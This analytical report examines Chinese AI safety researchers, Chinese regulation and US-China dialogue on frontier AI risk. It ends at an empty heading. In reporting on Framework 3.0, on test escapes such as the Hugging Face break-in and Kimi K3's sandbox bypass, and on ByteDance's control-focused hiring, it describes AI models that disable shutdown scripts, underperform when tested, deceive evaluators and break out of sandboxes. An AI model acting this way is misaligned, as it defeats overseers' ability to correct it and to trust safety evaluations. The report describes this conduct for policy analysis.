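# Chinese AI Companies' Safety Researchers and the Prospects for US-China Dialogue on Frontier AI

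## The companies, the institutions and the vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and in both countries some of the companies' employees study what could go wrong. The dangers that come up most are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance to attack computer networks or develop a weapon. Loss of control is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written about both for years. Outsiders know much less about safety researchers at Chinese companies, including who they are, whether they worry about the same dangers, and whether talks between the two groups would be useful. These questions became more practical in September 2026, when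 the American and Chinese governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI, according to The Indian Express.

### The Chinese developers

Six companies matter most. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are based in Hangzhou. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes the GLM models, are Beijing startups that grew out of Tsinghua University's alumni network. ByteDance, which created TikTok, is also in Beijing and develops its models in a division called Seed, which has its own safety team. Tencent, which owns WeChat, is based in Shenzhen, and its current model is Hy4.

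The companies are quite different businesses. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet giants with plenty of other income. Z.ai has listed its shares, and Moonshot has reportedly moved toward a listing in Hong Kong. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounts from July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. DeepSeek is also small, with about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025 (Zilan Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*), so it has few people to spare for thinking about governance.

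Most of these companies release open-weight models, so anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the finished model). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their leading models closed and sell access instead. By one count in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), users have downloaded Qwen models nearly a billion times. The Chinese companies' reasons for releasing open models look more commercial than political. Heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and Graylin found that Chinese customers pay little for text models, so growth has to come from abroad.

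The habit of releasing weights could change, though. Alibaba offers its newest large model, Qwen 4, only as a paid online service. Chatham House also relays a Financial Times report that government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether foreigners should be able to download their weights. Graylin could not tell whether the lab heads had not been told about the plan, whether officials disagreed among themselves, or whether the plan was narrower than it sounded.

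### How far behind the American leaders they are

Analysts usually measure the gap by how many months ago the best American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, and always by between four and 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, in which the company's own engineers acknowledge a gap of three to six months. Both DeepSeek and the US government have a stake in the comparison, but their estimates are not very far apart.

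In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, and for a few weeks the gap with the US seemed almost gone. By mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth, according to The Korea Times (2026), *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The general ranking was also a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 together that July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks.

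The autumn figures are worse for the Chinese side. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 46. The best models whose weights people could already download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. The gap between the leader and the best Chinese model was 12 points, up from three on the previous version of the index. Some of that increase comes from changes to the index, which Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers. The new version may well be a better measure, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

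A month later the gap had widened again, this time on the new version of the index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also cited an Epoch comparison that placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and an estimate that the overall gap could reach nine months. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Moonshot had by then released the weights of K3.1 Pro, so the strongest Chinese model on the index is again one that anyone can download.

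The averages hide large differences between tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine tests in the October index, but it scored 34% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Blind votes by ordinary users are similarly mixed. No Chinese model made the overall top 20 in the votes that ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) tabulates for the week of November 16, but Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth at building web pages.

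A gap of six to nine months is a fair summary for late 2026, and it is more likely to widen than to close over the next few releases. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. American developers have also become better at blocking distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. According to anonymous sources in a Reuters report, published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship, and Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

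### The rules and the bodies around the companies

China has binding rules on AI services for the public, chiefly the 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which apply when a company offers such a service to people in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that a provider may have to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. After launch, it has to police the content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators may also inspect the training data, its annotation and the algorithms, so the rules extend to training even though they apply only to public services. No independent evaluator has a right to continuing access while a company is developing a model. A company that only publishes weights may not count as providing a service to the public, which is a sizeable gap because Chinese developers mostly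 publish weights. According to Graylin, the authorities care mainly about information security and politically sensitive content, and much less about catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator that oversees the internet, and Chatham House counts it among the key bodies of the Communist Party. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, sets technical standards. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists specific dangers, including models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers validate safety during training. Zhao stressed that the framework is unenforceable guidance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state think tank under the industry ministry that also works on standards.

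Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is harder to classify because it both trains its own large models, the InternLM family, and runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares open and proprietary models on hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo, who heard its director Zhou Bowen speak in July, considers it perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. But he also sees it as awkward that the laboratory would be judging its competitors' models, and he found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand access to those models before release.

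Concordia AI is a private organisation in Beijing. Its founder, Brian Tse, described it in the *Chinese AI* episode of The Cognitive Revolution as an independent social enterprise that takes part in standards committees, helps companies write safety policies and convenes international meetings. Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia has counted about 31 groups in China that have published several papers on AI safety. Its English-language reports are among the fullest that foreigners have on the subject, but it also works with the companies it reports on.

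China has no single AI safety institute like the British one. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in early 2025, is a network of existing organisations. Triolo argues that Beijing prefers to spread the work across several bodies, as it has done in semiconductors and biotechnology. A company researcher abroad therefore has no single organisation to contact.

### What a governance researcher does

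A governance researcher at an AI company studies how AI should be tested, released, overseen or regulated. The job concerns decisions more than code. The researcher might draft the company's frontier safety framework, a written policy that lists dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and what the company will do if a model has them. They might also work out who at the company has the power to stop a release.

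Compliance officers, technical alignment researchers and governance researchers do different jobs, though the jobs look similar from outside. Suppose a company finishes training a model and finds it unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks. The compliance officer checks whether the filing and the security assessment meet the existing rules. If no rule covers the new capability, the officer may have nothing more to do. The technical alignment researcher works on the model itself, perhaps training it to refuse such requests or looking for signs that it behaves differently when it detects a test. The governance researcher has to ask whether the company should release the weights, what test result would change the answer, and whom to warn.

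A university professor can ask the same questions and has more freedom to publish the answers, but usually gets access to the model only when the public does and has no say in its release. A state-backed laboratory might test the model alongside its rivals and brief officials on the results. Its staff can have excellent technical knowledge but know nothing about the company's internal debate over whether to release the model.

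In practice one person often does two or three of these jobs, and at Chinese companies governance seems to be the least developed of them. Graylin's impression from Shanghai was that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not as a research priority of its own, and that their developers already find the existing rules burdensome. That impression rests on one visitor's conversations around one conference. Triolo saw much more movement on safety at the same event, but his best examples come from the Shanghai laboratory and institutes in Beijing, not from the companies. Job titles are therefore a weak guide, and a Western governance researcher looking for a counterpart may end up meeting a lawyer or a security engineer.

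### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers use "safety" for accidents, including a model acting against its developers' intentions, and "security" for protection against enemies and attacks. Chinese readers have to infer the meaning from context, and translators have to choose between the two words. For example, TC260's name and the title of its AI framework both contain *anquan*, but the English versions use "cybersecurity" in the name and "safety" in the title.

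The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so an American company and a Chinese company could both sign the sentence "A developer must ensure the *anquan* of its model before release" and then do entirely different work. If engineers read it as "safety", they have to check that the model will not injure its users or slip out of human control. If they read it as "security", they have to protect the weights from thieves and the service from hackers, and in official Chinese usage they also have to make sure that the model does not produce text that the state regards as a threat to stability.

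Contacts close to the Chinese regulators told Graylin that the working definition of *anquan* is security and control of information. Triolo agrees that the word has more often meant public safety and social stability, though he thinks this began to change with the July conference.

"Control" is similarly ambiguous. Chinese policy documents have long called for AI to be *kekong* (可控), "controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In July Xi Jinping used a different word, *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", in what Arcesati believes is his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. She thinks he meant AI systems going wrong, but doubts that this shows a concern with alignment as the international safety community understands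 it.

### Tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, such as the September 2026 negotiations, officials speak for their governments and can commit them. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, who cannot make promises for their governments and so can try out ideas without their countries having proposed them. Track 1.5 talks mix officials and private experts, and the officials usually attend in a personal capacity. An employee of an AI company who meets foreign counterparts will normally do so in Track 2 or Track 1.5 talks.

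The scheme depends on telling private experts from officials, which is not always easy in China. DeepSeek is partly state-owned, and Shanghai AI Laboratory depends on government support. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that the technology and policy worlds in Chinese cities are more closely linked than Silicon Valley and Washington are. A Chinese participant in a nominally private meeting may therefore speak more cautiously than an American one, and may also have a better chance of getting a message to someone in government.

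## What it means to share a concern

In September 2026 Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI and differ in how they frame and rank them, a remark that appears in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The same month the China analyst Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argued that the Chinese have a different set of worries, and that cooperation will be impossible until Americans understand them. Tse and Chan could both be right, because people use "sharing a concern" for at least five different things. Two people might:

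- recognise the same risk, meaning that both think it could really happen;
- rank it alike among everything else they worry about;
- expect it at about the same time;
- favour similar remedies;
- bear costs to reduce it, such as a late release or a lost customer.

Each of these can hold without the next. Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco and another in Hangzhou both read about the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both may accept that their own company's models could do the same, while the one in Hangzhou worries more about leaks of customer data. If both rank escapes as their top concern, one may expect a disaster within two years and the other within fifteen. If they agree on two years, they may still disagree about whether an outside evaluator should work inside the company or a regulator should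 inspect the finished model. Even if they agree on the evaluator, one company may delay its release for a month so the evaluator can finish, while the other releases on schedule.

People can also agree on a later item without agreeing on the earlier ones. Someone who expects runaway AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 can both want governments to warn each other about accidents. And a company can make sacrifices without being worried itself. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months, according to Outlook India, but they were waiting for the CAC to finish its rules.

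Costs show up in what companies do. An assessment of the other four should start with Chinese official and expert texts, because company researchers use the terms found there. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who attended July's conference in Shanghai, wrote in DigiChina's forum that the officials and academics on stage were signalling policy guidance that companies will interpret and may gain from following. A company paper may therefore use the official vocabulary whatever its author privately thinks.

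### Which risks the official texts recognise

The most important recent text is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, the third version in three years. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, released it on September 14. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it with state institutes, research bodies and companies under the CAC's guidance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers most of what a Western safety researcher would look for. It warns that a model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round its safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse its users' instructions. It cites cases from industry reports. One model altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or covered up what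 they had done. Models trying to raise a test score broke out of their isolated environment and got into real outside systems. The framework names no company, but that last case fits the July break-in at Hugging Face. The framework adds that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less trustworthy.

The preface also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of this kind, and that people need to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

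By 2026 the drafters could point to events that had already happened, but earlier versions were more speculative. According to Outlook India, the drafters said in 2024 only that they could not rule out a future AI that would obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2025 they added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and about abuse of open-source models in a standards roadmap from the same period.

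Recognition of AI safety concerns has also grown among Chinese researchers. Concordia's database recorded a couple of Chinese AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

The overlap is large but not complete. TC260 also lists foreign export controls, which it says could cut off China's supply of chips and software, in the same chapter as models that deceive their evaluators. Few American researchers would call export controls an AI safety problem, though they fit easily under *anquan*. The two sides can also fear the same event but blame different people for it. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Anthropic's staff also worry about AI-driven cyberattacks, but they don't usually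 see their own company as the likely threat.

The framework has no legal force, but companies have reasons to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it to assess companies, and that companies which follow it may win more trust from users. A company's lawyers would therefore probably want its safety documents to match the framework's headings. When a company report mentions deception of evaluators, the company might be worried about it, or might only be following the framework.

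### How they rank it

The clearest Chinese ranking of AI risks comes from a November 2025 safety report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. According to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind it. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) ranked as a medium-to-low priority, because CAICT considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium, because they already happen, though they do less damage.

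This result depends heavily on the method. Two of the three variables concern how near a risk is and only one concerns how severe it would be, so a distant catastrophe can easily rank below a minor problem that already exists. A researcher at Anthropic could accept all of CAICT's factual judgements and still rank loss of control first by giving severity more weight. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

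The report also predates the break-ins of summer 2026. By CAICT's method, the risk of a model escaping from a test and attacking a third party's computers should now score higher on both likelihood and maturity. That might not change the ranking, because CAICT was ranking a more extreme scenario in which nobody can control a self-aware AGI.

CAICT focused its testing on cyber misuse. It assessed 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Testers without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts. Jeffrey Ding, who translated the report for ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, notes that CAICT anonymized most of the reported results, so outsiders cannot tell which company has the most to fix. The report does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which is surprising because CAICT's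 president has publicly stressed those dangers.

CAICT observed that foreign evaluations focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Other texts show the same priorities. China's first national standards on AI security, which AI Safety in China covered in 2025, deal with current harms. A 90-page TC260 report on AI agents is mostly about data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described Chinese experts and people in industry as still focused mainly on practical matters such as chip restrictions, model filings and copyright.

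Some Chinese experts rank loss of control much higher. According to AI Safety in China, one group argued in May that it could set off crises in nuclear, biological and financial systems, and that only China and the US can lead the world to a workable response. The government may be undecided. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Beijing had raised AI safety as an issue to consider but had not settled on a position. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the first priority but also calls risk prevention the starting point and the goal.

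The US government does not rank loss of control first either. President Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China, according to *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026). The clearest difference in ranking is between Chinese institutions and the safety staff of a few American companies. The two countries are much closer on cyberattacks. Both governments worry about AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *China and the U.S. are competing for AI dominance* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

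### When they expect it

Chan thinks American and Chinese companies have different worries mainly because they expect takeoff, the point at which AI progress gets too fast for people to control, at different times. He writes that leading American companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement and that their leaders think takeoff may be close. Chinese companies also work on self-improvement, but they have less computing power and have progressed more slowly, so they believe takeoff is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to share that view.

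If that is what they expect, their other priorities make sense. They worry about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that depart from the official line on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, users who become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. They also have little reason to accept a slowdown over a crisis they do not think is near.

This fits CAICT's ranking, which placed loss of control lower because it was considered unlikely soon, not because it was considered harmless. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China likewise describes the AI race as a decade-long contest over whose technology the developing world will use. People who see the race that way probably do not expect a takeoff in 2028.

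Chan's argument is weakest in its evidence about what Chinese companies believe. He quotes nobody at a Chinese company on when takeoff might come. He relies instead on their shortage of computing power and on the absence of public warnings like the one Sam Altman of OpenAI gave in 2015, when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But the companies could be silent for other reasons. Beijing is pushing to put AI into every industry, and a founder might well hesitate to predict human extinction during that campaign.

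Some founders have also become more vocal. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's Tang Jie have both recently spoken in public about AGI and the need for safety evaluation, according to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (Xiao 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*). Their remarks fall far short of Altman's warning, but they suggest that AGI is no longer a preoccupation only outside China.

Framework 3.0 is harder to reconcile with Chan's account. He does not discuss it, although it came out a few days before his essay ran in the Indian press. TC260, a committee working under the internet regulator, says in the preface that self-improvement is already visible, which suggests that the committee does not consider it a distant prospect. But the sentence begins by taking the longer view, and TC260 gives no date for when humans might lose control. An official could believe that self-improvement has begun and still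 expect it to stay slow for decades.

Chan himself lists signs that Beijing is changing its mind. Besides Xi's July speech, he points to a senior CAC official who warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American break-outs. Chinese officials also reacted to a US security company's experimental AI-built tool that could rapidly take over WeChat accounts.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, gave a related explanation in DigiChina's forum. She wrote that decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. If she and Chan are right, Chinese concern should grow as Chinese models catch up with American ones. But officials seem to be reacting at least as much to American accidents, which do not depend on how good Chinese models are.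 Chinese models pose this problem too. In August researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox, an environment meant to confine it, at the UK AI Security Institute.

Western views are not uniform either. One frontier developer has reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code it added by May 2026 and that its model led 26% of internal research and development tasks by August, according to The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. Another expects a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither the reported percentages nor the forecast establishes when people would lose control. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but that it is much less clear how far this would speed up AI or create severe risks.

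Individual researchers' estimates also vary. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, who recently left Anthropic, said that people building these systems seriously believe it could happen by the end of this decade. A Chinese researcher who finds both views too alarming would agree with some American researchers.

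Chan is probably right that Chinese officials expect self-improving AI later than Anthropic's leaders do. How much later is unknown, and "a long way off" has been harder to defend since September.

### What they would do about it

The sharpest difference over remedies is about who can inspect a company, and when. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving an outside evaluator the same access to a model's training that an employee has, and adding checkpoints that take effect once a model shows specified dangerous abilities. Poe Zhao pointed out in The Indian Express that this is not American law. The comparison is therefore between an American company's proposal and China's existing system.

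Chinese officials prefer layered checks. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies behind Framework 3.0, describes a system in which the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the results, and the regulator reviews them and makes spot checks. Outsiders therefore have a role, but nobody has proposed that they work inside the laboratory. The system also has gaps. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

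China's plans for AI agents are more concrete. In May, three government bodies issued a policy requiring developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

A few Chinese experts go further than the government. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival. A World Internet Conference report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge proposed international emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. The CAC organises that conference, so the idea has at least reached people near the regulator.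 But Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law, and Beijing has not adopted a general slowdown.

Agreement looks easiest on measures that do not require a shared timetable. Chinese and American companies could both test whether a model tries to leave its sandbox and report it when one does. Xiao told the Los Angeles Times that discussing how to report and communicate in an AI emergency could help the two countries build technical confidence over time.

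### What to ask a company researcher

"Are you worried about loss of control?" is a poor question, because almost anyone who has read Framework 3.0 can say yes. More specific questions would separate the five claims:

- Recognition: "How might your own model deceive an evaluator, and what would you expect to see in the logs?" Someone who has only read the framework will repeat its examples. Someone who has worked on the problem will probably have a messier one.
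- Ranking: "If you had one more week before a release, which test would you run?" The researcher has to choose, and a test for banned political content might win.
- Timing: "In what year do you expect AI to do most of your company's research, and what result would make you bring that date forward?" A year is more useful than "soon", especially with a rough probability attached.
- Remedies: "Who outside the company should see the model before you publish the weights, and should they be able to stop you?"
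- Costs: "What did your company last delay, restrict or abandon because of a safety test?" Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia figures that the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke cites, so the answer may not be public.

Researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI should get the same questions, since their employers' public warnings do not show what any one of them would do with the extra week. A refusal to answer is weak evidence in either country, because the company's lawyers may simply have forbidden them to answer. Asking about a model that is already public would partly avoid this problem.

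## Who works on frontier risk inside Chinese companies, and what they say

Until October 2026, it was hard to find a researcher at a Chinese company to put those questions to, because most Chinese developers ran safety work as part of company-wide compliance. ByteDance then set up a separate safety team, which is now the obvious place to start. At the other companies, the people who have spoken publicly about severe risks are mostly founders, chief scientists and engineers, whose main job is not governance.

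### ByteDance's Alignment and Preparedness team

Seed, ByteDance's model-building division, announced its safety and alignment team, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, in an internal email. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, which drew on mainland reports of October 13, Yan Lin leads the team and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The team absorbed Seed's Responsible AI team and some of the people who had worked on chat models. UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* relays a report by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, which understood Seed to be the first frontier lab in mainland China with a separate safety and alignment department.

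The fullest account of the team's work is in a job listing from ByteDance. New researchers will:

- train agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) to deceive less, to exploit fewer loopholes in how they are scored, and to check whether they have permission before they act;
- test with outside specialists whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
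- build software that attacks the company's own models to find their weaknesses;
- monitor what models do, what they write in their reasoning and what happens inside them, and measure how easily a model could evade the monitors;
- reproduce real failures as experiments, to find out what caused them.

A safety researcher at Anthropic would recognise almost all of this. ByteDance would also like applicants to have worked on AI control, methods for getting safe work out of a model that may be acting against its developers. Whoever wrote the listing knows the field. AI control is a fairly specialised interest, and ByteDance could have matched the headings of the government's framework with a less specific listing.

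ByteDance Seed's recruitment page invites "10 top researchers worldwide" to apply. The jobs are mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, and the listing with American pay offers a base salary of $254,400 to $588,000. Ten people is very few for a company of ByteDance's size but a lot for China. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that only a handful of paid positions on AI risk exist there outside underfunded doctoral programmes, and that for most people the subject is more of a hobby.

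The promise of computing power matters more than the number of jobs, because chips are Chinese developers' scarcest resource. The News International reported that the team would get computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building frontier models. Seed's own wording is looser. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* quotes, in Spanish, a recruitment post in which Seed promised long-term investment and resources in keeping with frontier-model research. The job listing mentions "substantial compute resources". Neither gives a number of chips or a share of the total, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether Seed has kept its promise.

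OpenAI used the word "preparedness" for a team of its own in 2023, and described the team's task in a job advertisement as tracking and preparing for catastrophic risks, including those from models with AGI-level capabilities. ByteDance's listing covers many of the same tests and adds training the models themselves, but it does not mention catastrophe or AI systems that improve themselves. Seed's stated reason for the investment is also partly commercial. According to Lianhe Zaobao, people at Seed believe that safety and alignment will determine whether customers can use models at scale. This is plausible because few businesses would give an agent access to their systems if it might exceed its permissions. The commercial motive should protect the team's budget for work on agents, but it is a weaker reason to fund work on biological weapons risks, which few customers will ask about.

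The team does not seem to include a governance researcher. The listing's closest reference to governance work is a line about providing evidence to guide decisions on development and deployment. Lianhe Zaobao adds that the team will work with outside evaluators and write rules for how models should behave. The published accounts do not mention the team having any power to delay a release.

ByteDance also has a second unit with "safety" in its name, so a foreigner who writes to "ByteDance's safety department" could easily reach the wrong one. In August it reportedly created an AI data and safety department under Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department is alongside Seed, not within it, and grew out of a global data team. Most of its work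 is finding, generating and cleaning training data. But the duties in one ByteDance advertisement, for a job on Seed's Global Data Team, include following safety research across universities and industry, finding the limits of existing evaluations and proposing better ones. Those duties are closer to governance research than anything in the Alignment and Preparedness listing.

### The other companies

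If The Paper is right that Seed was the first frontier developer in China to have a separate safety and alignment department, no other had one by mid-October 2026. The others may well have smaller teams inside their research or compliance departments, but the people on them are hard to name.

The most prominent individual is Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who used to work at OpenAI. Tencent also has an AI safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations, according to Mint's *how is China guarding its AI models?*. Alibaba has published principles for Qwen that include reliability, privacy and human oversight, and Qwen's engineers write about misbehaving agents in their technical papers.

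Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. According to ChinAI, they called this a "new type of content security risk". The finding concerns what the model might say and has little to do with weapons or loss of control.

Moonshot's public statements on safety come from the company, not from named researchers. Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after outside researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. DeepSeek told users to restrict its agents' permissions, isolate complex tasks and require human approval for important operations. An October issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents, so someone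 at DeepSeek works on that problem. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's Tang Jie have publicly discussed safety evaluation, but their remarks do not show who does it at their companies.

Governance researchers are scarce partly because of how Chinese companies divide work with the government and how their compliance staff spend their time. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and spent two weeks in China in July, suspects that companies and officials both regard setting standards as the government's job, and that a company publishing its own would seem to be overstepping. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that when companies test models for regulators, the overwhelming majority of the hours go to political content and social issues. A Chinese employee with "safety" in their job title may therefore work mostly on censorship.

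If Labenz is right, the shortage of governance researchers is weak evidence about how worried company staff are. An engineer at DeepSeek could worry deeply about loss of control and still think that writing a policy on it was someone else's job.

### What they say about weapons and cyberattacks

Yao Shunyu has made the clearest statement from a named company scientist. At an event in Hong Kong in November 2026, he said that models' cyber abilities, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". Ding and Anderson quote him in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, an article on how Chinese developers have weakened their models' offensive abilities.

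Western companies said much the same thing earlier. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that by December 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices develop biological weapons. Yao spoke 11 months later and still used the future tense. Part of the delay could reflect the models he works with, since the best Chinese models trail the American leaders by six to nine months. OpenAI already describes GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capabilities as critical in its summary of the model on its *Safety Systems* page.

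Yao's remark shows that a senior person at a Chinese company can voice this concern in public. It is weaker evidence of what his colleagues think, because he may have brought the concern with him from OpenAI.

Moonshot was more specific about what it would do. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, the company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This commitment is weaker than it sounds, because if the "absolute frontier" includes closed American models, Moonshot could keep its word while publishing a model capable of serious attacks, as long as one of those American models was better at hacking. Anthropic, by contrast, offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work. Moonshot replies that open models also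 help defenders inspect their own software.

The timing makes Moonshot's motives hard to determine. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot may have been worried about hackers, the Ministry of Commerce, or both. American companies have mixed motives too, since they face regulators and customers who do not want to be hacked.

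### Loss of control, as engineers describe it

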